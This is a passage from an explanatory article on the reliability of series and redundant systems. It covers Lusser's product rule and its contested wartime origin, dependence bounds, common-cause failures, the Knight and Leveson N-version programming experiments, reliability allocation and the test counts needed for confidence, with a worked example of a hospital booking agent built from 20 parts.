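# Reliability of systems with many unverified parts, and how to decide when they are ready for release

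## What it means for a complex system to be ready

Reliability engineering studies how likely a product is to work, how it fails, and how to make failure rarer. It developed around military equipment during and after the Second World War. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) describes how products with many parts often did not work in those years, even though each part was of high quality. People still have to decide whether to launch a rocket or switch on software, usually before every part has run in the conditions it will meet.

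### The basic terms

Reliability is the probability that a system does its stated job, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Carhart's *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (RAND, 1952) gave nearly the same definition and applied it to a rocket motor, which must hold its thrust within certain limits for a set burning time. In a large sample, most motors start inside the limits, but some drift out as they burn. The reliability is the share of motors still inside them at the end. A reliability figure therefore means little without the limits, time and conditions that go with it. Narrower limits or a longer burn would lower the figure for the same motor. Heat can also lower the reliability of guidance, because high temperatures in flight can make the performance of electron tubes vary far more than it does in the laboratory.

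A part is anything the analyst treats as one unit with one reliability. A subsystem is a group of parts that together do one job, such as guidance, and an analyst who doesn't need to look inside it can treat it as a single part. A series system works only if all its parts work, but the parts need not be arranged in a line or run one after another. Carhart observed that most of a missile's components are in series, whereas a piloted aircraft carries standby equipment and a copilot.

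Verification checks whether a part matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. A part can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a link to a clinic's calendar may return free slots in the agreed format while the receptionists keep the real availability in a spreadsheet that the link never reads.

An unverified component is a part that a system depends on but that has not been tested or analyzed under the intended conditions of use. A part that has passed laboratory tests can still be unverified if the tests did not reproduce those conditions. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, a 1954 paper, argued that a laboratory could measure a component's reliability if the component met only one or two kinds of stress. A missile meets many stresses at once, and the paper held that no practical laboratory procedure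 could reproduce the mixture, though flight tests of the whole missile came close. Carhart worried that without good data on real shocks and temperatures, engineers would design missiles to survive the simulation instead of the flight.

A release decision is the choice to put a system into real use, for particular users, based on the evidence available at the time. A system is ready when that evidence justifies that use. It may be ready for a trial with fifty patients but far from ready for a national service.

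### The product rule

Suppose the parts of a series system are independent, which a University of Texas teaching text defines to mean that the chance of one part working or failing does not depend on the state of any other. The reliability of the system is then the product of the reliabilities of its parts:

R = r1 × r2 × ... × rn

The reliabilities multiply because each part fails in some of the attempts in which all the earlier parts worked. Out of 1,000 attempts, a first part with reliability 0.99 works in about 990. A second part with the same reliability works in 99% of those, or about 980, and each further part fails in 1% of whatever remains. With n parts of equal reliability r, the system's reliability is R = rⁿ.

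| Number of parts | Reliability of each part | Reliability of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

When failures are rare, the chance that the system fails is roughly the sum of the chances that its parts fail. A hundred parts that each fail once in 10,000 uses give a system that fails about once in 100. This approximation becomes inaccurate when the sum is large (a hundred parts at 1% each add up to 100%, but the true figure is 63%), but it explains why a system with many parts needs such reliable ones. Carhart worked backwards from an abort rate of 5%, which people generally accepted for piloted aircraft. Each component may fail 1% of the time if the missile consists of five large ones, but only 0.1% of the time if the analyst divides the same missile into 50 smaller ones.

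The missile is the same in both calculations, but dividing it more finely spreads the same allowance for failure over more items. Carhart put the V-2, the German ballistic rocket, at about 30,000 parts and its reliability in combat at 75 to 80%. If every part had been essential and had failed independently, 75% reliability would imply that the average part failed about once in 100,000 flights. Some parts were surely not essential, so the actual requirement was looser, but the figure gives a rough idea of the scale.

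Independence between parts is a strong assumption. Parts that share a power supply, a manufacturer or a software library can fail together, and multiplying their separate reliabilities then gives the wrong reliability for the whole system.

### Where the rule came from

Engineers often call the formula Lusser's law, after the German aircraft designer Robert Lusser, and a story usually comes with it. In Høyland and Rausand's telling, a group under Wernher von Braun was developing the V-1, the pilotless flying bomb that Germany later aimed at London. Despite careful work and high-quality parts, the first ten missiles all exploded on the launching pad or came down too soon, in the English Channel. The group called in Lusser, "a mathematician", as a consultant, and he quickly derived the product rule.

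Much of this cannot be right. Lusser was an engineer at Fieseler, the firm that built the V-1's airframe, and had sketched the missile's design in February 1942 with Fritz Gosslau of the engine maker Argus. Von Braun led work on the rival V-2. The main V-1 flight tests took place at Peenemünde, on the Baltic, so a missile that fell in the English Channel almost certainly came from the combat launches that began in June 1944. By then, one test missile had flown 245 kilometres and landed within a kilometre of its target.

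The opening attack went badly, but not quite as badly as the story has it. According to a New Zealand history of the air war in the digital archive NZETC, the first bomb of 13 June crashed at Swanscombe in Kent. Crews launched ten more within the hour. Four of them crossed the English coast, and one reached London. The National Archives in Britain reports that the official count for that first raid was four bombs fallen, one fewer than the New Zealand account implies. Nine bombs launched on 12 June never reached England, and they may be the source of "the first ten", though that is a guess.

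The explosions on the pad and von Braun's name fit the V-2 better. Carhart, writing seven years after the war, recorded that the first V-2 rose three feet and blew up, destroying its test station. The next two exploded at 16,000 feet. The fourth and fifth worked, but the next 13 failed, so two of the 18 succeeded. Later writers may have confused the two weapons.

It is also uncertain who worked out the rule. A textbook footnote on the site Technocrazed repeats an account by Bazovsky, an early writer on reliability, in which the V-1 designers first assumed that the missile would be as reliable as its weakest part. When that proved too optimistic, they used the average reliability of the parts, which was worse. A mathematician, Erich Pieruschka, then helped them formulate the correct rule, which multiplies the reliabilities of all the parts. For three parts with reliabilities of 0.99, 0.95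 and 0.80, the weakest-part rule gives 0.80, the average gives 0.91 and the product gives 0.75. In 1952 Carhart was still comparing a missile to a chain no stronger than its weakest link. That comparison is correct as an upper limit on reliability, but the designers' first rule mistakenly used the limit as the estimate.

Bazovsky's account at least explains how a mathematician came into the story, but it is second-hand, and other retellings are loose about dates. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* lists Lusser's work on V-1 testing under 1941, before the design existed, and assigns Pieruschka's studies of how to fund missile reliability to the same period. A speaker at an American missile symposium in 1960 dated a paper by Pieruschka on that subject to 1955, when he was at Redstone Arsenal, the US Army's missile centre in Huntsville, Alabama. Lusser's own biography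 also fits the story awkwardly, because the main flaw he is said to have found in the V-1 was a single weak part, a wing spar too small for its load.

Lusser's American career is easier to trace. Reid Collins, a broadcast journalist who had interviewed him in the 1950s, described it in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*. Lusser came to the United States in 1948 and worked for the Navy and then the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1953 he joined von Braun at Redstone Arsenal, where he headed the reliability section, and he returned to Germany in January 1959. He wrote many papers on reliability in these years. But multiplying independent probabilities is much older than missiles, and Carhart was already applying it to them in 1952 without citing Lusser. The rule is probably called "Lusser's law" more because Lusser kept pressing it on rocket engineers than because he discovered it at Peenemünde.

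Lusser pressed the multiplication rule too far when he told Collins in the mid-1950s that "man can never go to the moon", because too many things had to go right. He died in January 1969, a few months before the first landing. The multiplication was sound, but it only converts the reliabilities of parts into the reliability of a system. Engineers need other methods to determine what the part reliabilities are, how far they can be raised, and how a design might avoid depending on every part at once.

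### A booking agent with 20 parts

Modern software has the same gap. In an invented example, a hospital wants to book appointments with an AI agent, a program in which a language model acts through other software. The agent depends on 20 parts, including the model itself and a retrieval index, the searchable store of clinic rules and doctors' lists that the model uses. Tool connectors link the model to the calendar, the patient record and the text-message service. A permission service controls what the agent may read or change, a monitor flags suspicious actions, and a rollback switch restores the previous version of the software if a change goes wrong.

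The system's job on each request is to book the right slot for the right patient and change nothing else, with its safeguards working throughout. By that definition, all 20 parts are in series, meaning the system fails if any one of them fails. A looser definition would exclude the rollback switch, since most bookings never need it, and would raise the reliability figure without any change to the software.

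The team has tested 8 of the 20 parts under the hospital's own conditions. Some of the other 12 may have run elsewhere for years, which is encouraging, but other hospitals' calendars have different quirks. If all 20 parts are independent and have a reliability of 0.99, the agent handles 82% of requests correctly. If the 12 untested parts have a reliability of 0.95 instead, it handles 50% correctly.

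| Reliability of each of the 12 untested parts | Reliability of the whole agent |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 |

The eight tested parts stay at 0.99 in every row, so the agent's reliability can't exceed 0.92. How far it falls below that depends on the other 12 parts, about which the team has no direct evidence. At 1,000 requests a day, the agent would fail about 180 times if those 12 parts were at 0.99 and about 500 times if they were at 0.95. With the 12 at 0.95, making the eight tested parts perfect would raise the agent's reliability only from 50% to 54%. For the agent to reach 99%, each of the 20 parts would need a reliability of about 0.9995. Even showing that a part reaches 0.99 takes many test runs.

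### Three questions before release

A figure such as 82% is only part of the basis for a release decision. The people responsible have to ask how reliable the system is, how sure they are of that estimate, and how bad a failure would be.

Knowing how reliable a system is can matter as much as how reliable it is. "Confidence can be more vital than basic reliability", a speaker told the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960). He admitted that he was oversimplifying, but said that military planners would do better with a low reliability they were sure of than a perfect one they doubted, because they can plan for a known weakness. Likewise, if the hospital knows that the agent fails on 18% of requests, it can put enough staff on the telephones. But if the 82% success rate is only an assumption about 12 untested parts, the hospital may get nearly three times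 the calls it planned for.

Past performance does not automatically supply that knowledge. After the war, American crews fired 68 captured V-2s at White Sands, New Mexico, with help from German technical staff. Of these, 32 (47%) succeeded, well below Carhart's figure of 75 to 80% for the same rocket in German combat service. Engineers established the cause of only 6 of the 36 failures.

Readiness also depends on how much harm each failure does, which reliability doesn't measure because it counts all failures equally. Carhart's 5% abort rate was tolerable for aircraft, which usually come back after an aborted mission. A missile that aborts is lost along with its warhead, so the same rate for atomic missiles would waste a twentieth of the stockpile. The booking agent's failures also vary in severity. It can show an error message and send the patient to the switchboard, or it can cancel a cancer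 scan without telling anyone. A hospital could reasonably release an agent that fails on 18% of requests if good tests support that figure and every failure is minor. It could also reasonably hold back an agent that its makers believe fails on 1%, if some of those failures are silent cancellations and nobody has yet tested the monitor that should catch them.

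## How the reliabilities of parts combine

Lusser's product rule holds only if the parts are independent. The chain rule of probability holds for any parts at all:

R = P(part 1 works) × P(part 2 works, given that part 1 works) × P(part 3 works, given that parts 1 and 2 work) × ...

The second factor is part 2's reliability in only those uses where part 1 worked, so it may differ from part 2's overall reliability. If both parts share a power supply and most of their failures are power failures, part 2 works nearly every time part 1 does, because the power is on whenever part 1 works. If the parts are independent, the chain rule becomes the product rule.

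ReliaSoft's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability* points out that analysts must use conditional probabilities whenever one component's failure changes the failure rates of the others. Analysts rarely have these probabilities. Testing each part separately measures how often part 2 works, but not how often it works when part 1 does. It therefore helps to know how much dependence between parts can change the system's reliability.

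### Limits under any dependence

A series system fails on every use in which at least one part fails. The number of such uses can't exceed the sum of the parts' separate failures, and it can't be smaller than the number of failures of the worst part. If part i has reliability ri and fails with probability qi = 1 − ri, then

1 − (q1 + q2 + ... + qn) ≤ R ≤ the smallest ri

The reliability of a system that needs all ten of its parts to work depends on how often the parts fail together. Suppose each part has a reliability of 0.99, so it fails in 10 of 1,000 uses. If no two parts ever fail on the same use, the system fails 100 times and its reliability is 0.90. If all ten always fail together, the system fails only 10 times and its reliability is 0.99. If the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is 0.904, very close to the minimum, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance.

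For very reliable parts, the lower limit is almost as high as the product, and it holds whether or not the parts are independent. The hospital booking agent with 20 parts at 0.9995 would have a reliability of at least 0.99 however its parts affected one another. With many mediocre parts, the limits are nearly useless. A system of a hundred parts at 0.99 could have any reliability from 0 to 0.99, and the product rule's 0.37 is just one possibility in that range.

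### Which way the product rule errs

Dependence usually runs in one direction. Heat, a bad batch or a power cut makes several parts worse at once. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, gave this kind of dependence an exact definition, and *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) set out the general theory. Random variables T1, ..., Tn are associated if

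Cov[F(T1, ..., Tn), G(T1, ..., Tn)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions F and G that never decrease when one of the variables increases. Covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. For parts that either work (1) or fail (0), it is enough to check functions that are themselves 0 or 1. Each of these describes a system built from the parts, in which repairing a part never breaks the system. Association then means that learning that one such system works never lowers the chance that another works.

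The result for series systems follows in two steps. Let F be 1 if part 1 works, and let G be 1 if all the other parts work. Nonnegative covariance gives

P(all work) ≥ P(part 1 works) × P(all the others work)

Repeating this step for each remaining part gives P(all work) ≥ r1 × r2 × ... × rn. The product rule therefore never overstates the reliability of a series system whose parts are associated, for example through a shared cause, and may understate it. Esary and colleagues also proved that if the parts' successes are associated, so are their failures, which gives P(all fail) ≥ q1 × q2 × ... × qn. A set of backups fails only when all of them fail, so multiplying the failure probabilities of associated backups can overstate their reliability.

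Two other results make association easy to recognize without a tedious proof from the definition. Independent variables are associated, and so are any nondecreasing functions of associated variables. Suppose each part needs its own mechanism and a common power supply, and the mechanisms and the supply fail independently. Repairing a mechanism or the supply never makes a part fail, so the parts are associated. The same reasoning applies to most shared causes of failure.

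Parts can also be negatively dependent, so that one part's failure makes the others less likely to fail. Suppose exactly one of ten fuses in a box is bad, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Each fuse then has reliability 0.9, and the product rule gives a 35% chance that all ten work, when the true chance is zero. Joag-Dev and Proschan's *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* studies this kind of dependence, which arises when items are drawn from a fixed stock without replacement. Here the product rule overestimates the reliability of a system that needs every part to work. It underestimates the reliability of a system with backups, because two of these fuses can never both be bad.

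### Block diagrams and backups

A reliability block diagram shows which combinations of working parts keep a system going. Each part is a block, and the system works if an unbroken path of working blocks runs from one side of the diagram to the other. Blocks in a row are in series. Blocks side by side are in parallel, which means that any one of them is enough. If parallel parts are independent, their combined reliability is

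R = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)...(1 − rn)

Many systems fall between these extremes and need at least k of their n parts. If the parts are independent and all have reliability r, then

R = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly i parts work. A system with six pumps at 0.85 that needs four of them has a reliability of 0.953, much better than any one pump. Course notes from Auburn University apply the formulas to four parts at 0.95:

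| Parts needed | System reliability | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 (series) | 0.815 | 185,494 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.986 | 14,019 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.9995 | 481 |
| 1 of 4 (parallel) | 0.999994 | 6 |

The diagram has to show which combinations of working parts let the system do its job, rather than how the hardware is arranged. ReliaSoft gives the example of a four-engine aircraft that can fly on any two engines, which is a 2-out-of-4 system. If the aircraft can't stay up after losing both engines on one side, the diagram becomes two parallel pairs in series. If each engine has a reliability of 0.95, this change lowers the aircraft's reliability from 0.9995 to 0.995, which makes failure about ten times as likely.

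The placement of backups also affects reliability. Suppose a system has three parts in series, each with a reliability of 0.9, and the designer can use two of each. Two complete copies of the system give 0.927, because one failed part in each copy stops the whole system. Duplicating each part separately gives 0.970, because the system fails only if both copies of the same part fail. The second design needs connections that let either copy of a part work with either copy of the next, and the calculation assumes these connections never fail.

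Some larger diagrams don't break down into rows and pairs. For these, analysts can list the minimal cuts, which are the smallest sets of parts whose joint failure stops the system. The system works only if every cut contains at least one working part, so it behaves like a series of parallel groups. Esary and colleagues proved that multiplying the reliabilities of these groups gives a lower bound on the system's reliability if the parts are associated over time. In one of the Auburn University examples, the bound is 0.770 and the true reliability is 0.798. But the group reliabilities must be right. If an analyst calculates them by multiplying the failure probabilities of dependent parts, they will be too high, and their product may no longer be a lower bound.

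### Failures with a shared cause

The beta-factor model is a simple correction for this error. It splits the failure probability q of each backup into two shares. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the backups at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to each one. For two backups,

P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If two backups each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. If a tenth of each backup's failures are shared, the probability of a shared failure is 0.001, and the probability that both fail separately in the same use is 0.009², or 0.000081. Both backups then fail together about 11 times in 10,000 uses.

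| Backups | Total failures per 10,000 uses, β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

With β at 0.1, the third backup prevents less than one failure in 10,000 uses, and the fourth prevents almost none. The Auburn University notes give an equivalent formula, which multiplies the reliability of the parallel group by the reliability of the common cause. On a block diagram, the common cause is one more block in series with all the backups, and no number of backups can make the whole more reliable than that block.

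Shared failures make a pair of backups much less reliable, but they make a chain slightly more reliable. In the same example, two parts that each fail 100 times in 10,000 uses have 200 failures between them. A double failure puts two of these in the same use, so the number of uses with at least one failure is 200 minus the number of double failures. That is 199 if the parts are independent and about 189 if a tenth of their failures are shared. With shared failures, a chain, which fails when either part does, therefore fails about 5% less often, while a pair of backups, which fails only when both parts do, fails eleven times as often.

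The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always disables every backup, although a real one might disable two of four. β is also hard to estimate, because joint failures are rare in any one plant or fleet. But leaving β out amounts to setting it to zero, and accidents have shown that this can be very wrong. Knight and Leveson, whose software experiment comes next, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

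### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Copying a program gives no protection against its bugs, since every copy fails on the same inputs. In the 1970s Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, two or more fail on the same input about three times in a million. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used a pair for signalling around Gothenburg, with the signals turning red if the two programs disagreed.

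*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. The sets differed because using the same tests for every program could have filtered out the mistakes they shared.

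The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests in an earlier study. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst was right on 99%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 inputs would be expected to cause multiple failures, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level.

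One pair of programs shows how strong the dependence could be. Of the million inputs, a Virginia program failed on 323 and an Irvine program on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. In fact, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed such errors to gaps in the programmers' mathematics rather than to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Even the most experienced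 real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

Voting still helped, though by much less than the theory predicted. In figures that Knight and Leveson published later, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

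### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can write programs that fail together. They let θ(x) stand for the share of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would fail on input x. It measures how hard that input is. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ(x). Two programs written separately both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

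P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so even programs written independently can fail together more often than the first term predicts. Suppose that 99% of inputs never cause trouble and that 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. One program fails once in 1,000 uses, and two would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. They actually fail together once in 10,000 uses, because the same inputs are hard for both.

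In a hypothetical but plausible example, Eckhardt and Lee gave programs an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000, with the hardest inputs making 10% of programs fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would have a failure probability below one in a billion. Because the inputs varied in difficulty, reaching that level took 17 programs. Adding programs can even make the vote less reliable on some inputs, because if 60% of programmers get an input wrong, the majority is more likely to be wrong on it as the number of programs grows.

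The formula also suggests having the two teams work by different methods, a remedy that Littlewood and Miller developed. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance is smaller when different inputs are hard for each method. If it is negative, which is possible, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would, like the fuses in the box. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) cites this argument as a reason to vary how the programs are made, and tests whether doing so works.

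Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, 48 passed the entry test, and two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Changing the language made little difference. Shape of Code counted at least 424 inputs in each language on which two or more programs failed, and the three counts imply that at least 416 of the 429 inputs caused joint failures in every language. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which every agent had to read. Voting again helped, reducing average failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for three.

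### The dispute over the experiment

The 1986 result angered supporters of N-version programming, above all Avizienis at UCLA and his former students. They called the student programs casual work and the 200-input entry test inadequate, and said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a later UCLA study in which six teams wrote a flight-control program from a 64-page specification. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

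In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 that nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence. Counting identical faults does not test for it, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Many of the faults behind the joint failures in their own experiment had looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined these faults in detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Knight and Leveson also argued that the long UCLA specification reduced diversity, because it prescribed algorithms that their own six-page specification had left open.

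Their programs had the better quality figures, failing on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The critics reasonably objected that programs of a few hundred lines are weak evidence about systems with millions, but the UCLA program was small too.

A NASA team led by Eckhardt, which included Kelly, one of the critics, then tested the independence assumption in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, and the team ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the programs again did not fail independently, and voting among three cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. It seems settled that nobody should assume separately written programs fail independently.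 Whether three programs are worth their cost is a different question, and few of these experiments compared them with spending the same money on better testing of one.

Whether parts fail independently matters most when the reliability targets are extreme. US aviation rules treat a critical failure as acceptable at about one in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such levels, so a designer who relies on it to reach one in a billion is guessing.

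### Dividing a target among the parts

Designers often start with a target for the whole system and have to work back to the parts, which engineers call reliability allocation. For a system target R and n parts in series, the simplest method gives every part the same requirement, r = R^(1/n). Bien (1969) calculated these requirements for NASA in *Tables of Component Reliability for Binomial Redundancy Applications*. For a system target of 0.99, each part needs a reliability of 0.998995 if there are ten parts, 0.999899 if there are 100 and 0.999990 if there are 1,000.

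Dividing the permitted failures among the parts, as Carhart did with his 5% abort rate, is easier and safer. With 100 parts, each needs a reliability of 0.9999 instead of 0.999899, a trivial difference. The lower limit then guarantees that the system meets its target, however the parts' failures depend on one another.

Spares relax the requirement much more. Bien had in mind spacecraft radiators made of hundreds of sealed vapour chambers, each of which a meteoroid could puncture. Thicker walls make a chamber more reliable but also heavier. For a radiator with 100 chambers and a target of 0.99:

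| Chambers that must survive | Reliability each chamber needs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999899 |
| 95 | 0.982 |
| 90 | 0.951 |
| 80 | 0.876 |

Five spare chambers let the designer accept punctures in nearly 2% of chambers instead of 0.01%. Bien assumed that chambers fail independently, which is reasonable for stray meteoroids but not for a bad weld repeated on every chamber.

Dividing the permitted failures equally among the parts is rarely the cheapest choice. If one part is a mature design that can easily reach 0.9999 and another is new, it makes sense to give the new part most of the permitted failures. In a series system of independent parts, a small rise in one part's reliability raises the system's by that amount times the product of all the other reliabilities. This product is largest for the weakest part, so improving that part by a given amount helps the system most. In a parallel system,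 as ReliaSoft notes, the same improvement helps most when made to the strongest part.

In a parallel system, improving the most reliable part helps most only if effort is measured in equal steps of reliability. Take three backups with reliabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which all fail together 6 times in 1,000. Raising the best from 0.9 to 0.95 halves its failures and reduces the total to 3. Raising the worst from 0.7 to 0.75 removes only a sixth of its failures and reduces the total to 5. Halving the failures of any one backup would halve the total, so the best choice is the backup whose failures are cheapest to halve. In a series system, the best choice is the part where a given sum of money removes the most failures.

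Both rules can misdirect effort when backups share a cause of failure. If two backups each fail 1% of the time and share a tenth of their failures, they fail together in 10.8 of every 10,000 uses. Halving the shared failures reduces this to 5.8, while halving the separate failures of both backups reduces it only to 10.2.

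## What testing can prove about parts and whole systems

After a reliability target is divided among the parts, someone has to show that each part meets its share. The usual evidence is a run of tests with no failures. A longer run proves more, and high targets need very long runs.

### How many clean tests are enough

If a part has reliability R and its tests are independent of one another, it passes n tests in a row with probability Rⁿ. A part with a reliability of exactly 0.99 passes 100 tests in a row 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 hardly rules it out. It passes 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. After 299 clean tests, either the part's reliability is at least 0.99 or something with a chance of less than one in 20 has happened. Here 0.99 is the lower confidence bound at 95% confidence, meaning the lowest reliability still compatible with the results. Setting Rⁿ equal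 to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, and solving for n gives the number of clean tests needed:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

| Reliability to show | Clean tests at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If n tests all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, therefore requires ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

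The 95% confidence level means that a part with a reliability below 0.99 has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. It is not the probability that a part that passed is good. If a supplier made only bad parts, every part that passed would still be bad. To say how likely a particular part is to be good, an assessor also needs an estimate of how likely it was to be good before testing.

Each failure during testing increases the number of tests required. Showing 0.99 reliability at 95% confidence takes 473 tests with one failure and 628 with two. The team has to choose its plan in advance. If it plans for 299 tests with no failures and extends to 473 only after seeing one, a part with 0.99 reliability has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the team fixes the fault, it has a new version of the part that the earlier tests didn't cover.

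### From tested parts to a tested system

Suppose each of the k parts of a series system passes its own tests, n1 tests for part 1, n2 for part 2 and so on. If the parts are independent, the probability of this whole clean record is

r1^n1 × r2^n2 × ... × rk^nk

Let m be the smallest number of tests that any part received. Further tests can only make a clean record less likely, so

P(clean record) ≤ (r1 × r2 × ... × rk)^m = R^m

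This is the probability that the assembled system would pass m tests in a row. The clean record is therefore at least as good as m clean tests of the whole system, and the least-tested part determines the lower bound on the system's reliability, which is (1 − C)^(1/m).

For the hospital booking agent, 299 clean tests of each of the 20 parts support a reliability of 0.99 for the whole agent, even though 299 tests of one part support only 0.99 for that part. If all 20 parts were at 0.99, the agent would be at 0.82, but the chance of passing all 5,980 tests would be below one in 10²⁶. The results are consistent with one part being as low as 0.99 if the other 19 are nearly perfect, or with all 20 being at about 0.9995, and both cases put the agent at 0.99.

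| Tests of the least-tested part, all clean | Reliability supported for the whole system at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 |

If 19 parts have passed 3,000 tests each and the last has passed ten, the bound is 0.74, because a part with 0.74 reliability passes ten tests in a row 5% of the time. More tests of the other 19 would not raise the bound, but 289 more passes in a row for the last part would raise it to 0.99. A single untested part lowers the bound to zero, and the booking agent has 12. The agent may still work well, but the part tests can't rule out that it never works.

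### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the parts are independent once they are assembled. The bound still holds when parts share causes of failure, because the product rule never overstates the reliability of a series system whose parts are associated. But the tests must include the shared cause as often as real use does. Tests run on a laboratory's steady power supply, for example, don't measure the effect of power cuts. The bound can fail when parts are negatively dependent, as in the box that always holds one bad fuse.

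The tests of each part must also be independent. Sending the same request 299 times through software that always responds to it the same way amounts to one test. Failures can also cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers runs in which one failure changes the chance that the next run fails. Suppose a part fails on 1% of runs overall, but after each failure it has a 90% chance of failing again on the next run. Its failures come in batches with long clean stretches between them, so it passes 299 runs in a row about 73% of the time. A tester would need nearly 3,000 clean runs to reach 95% confidence that the part is no worse than this.

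Tests of individual parts don't cover faults between them. Suppose the language model sends appointment times in London time and the calendar connector expects Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Each passes its own tests, but every booking from late March to late October is off by an hour. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, though no single component seems to have failed. Pan and colleagues also treat test results as valid only for the exact configuration tested.

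Testing the assembled agent avoids several of these assumptions. If the hospital makes 299 bookings without a failure under real conditions, they support a reliability of 0.99 for the whole agent, regardless of how its parts depend on one another. They also test the connections between parts. The conditions still have to be realistic, and tests in January would miss the time-zone fault. Ordinary bookings also test only the parts they use. If nobody has used the rollback switch and no suspicious action has reached the monitor, both remain untested no matter how many bookings the agent makes.

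### Prior beliefs about untested parts

Bayesian statistics offers a way to give untested parts a number. The assessor starts with a probability distribution for the unknown reliability, called the prior, and updates it with the test results to get the posterior. A uniform prior treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the posterior is proportional to rⁿ, and the expected reliability is

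(n + 1) / (n + 2)

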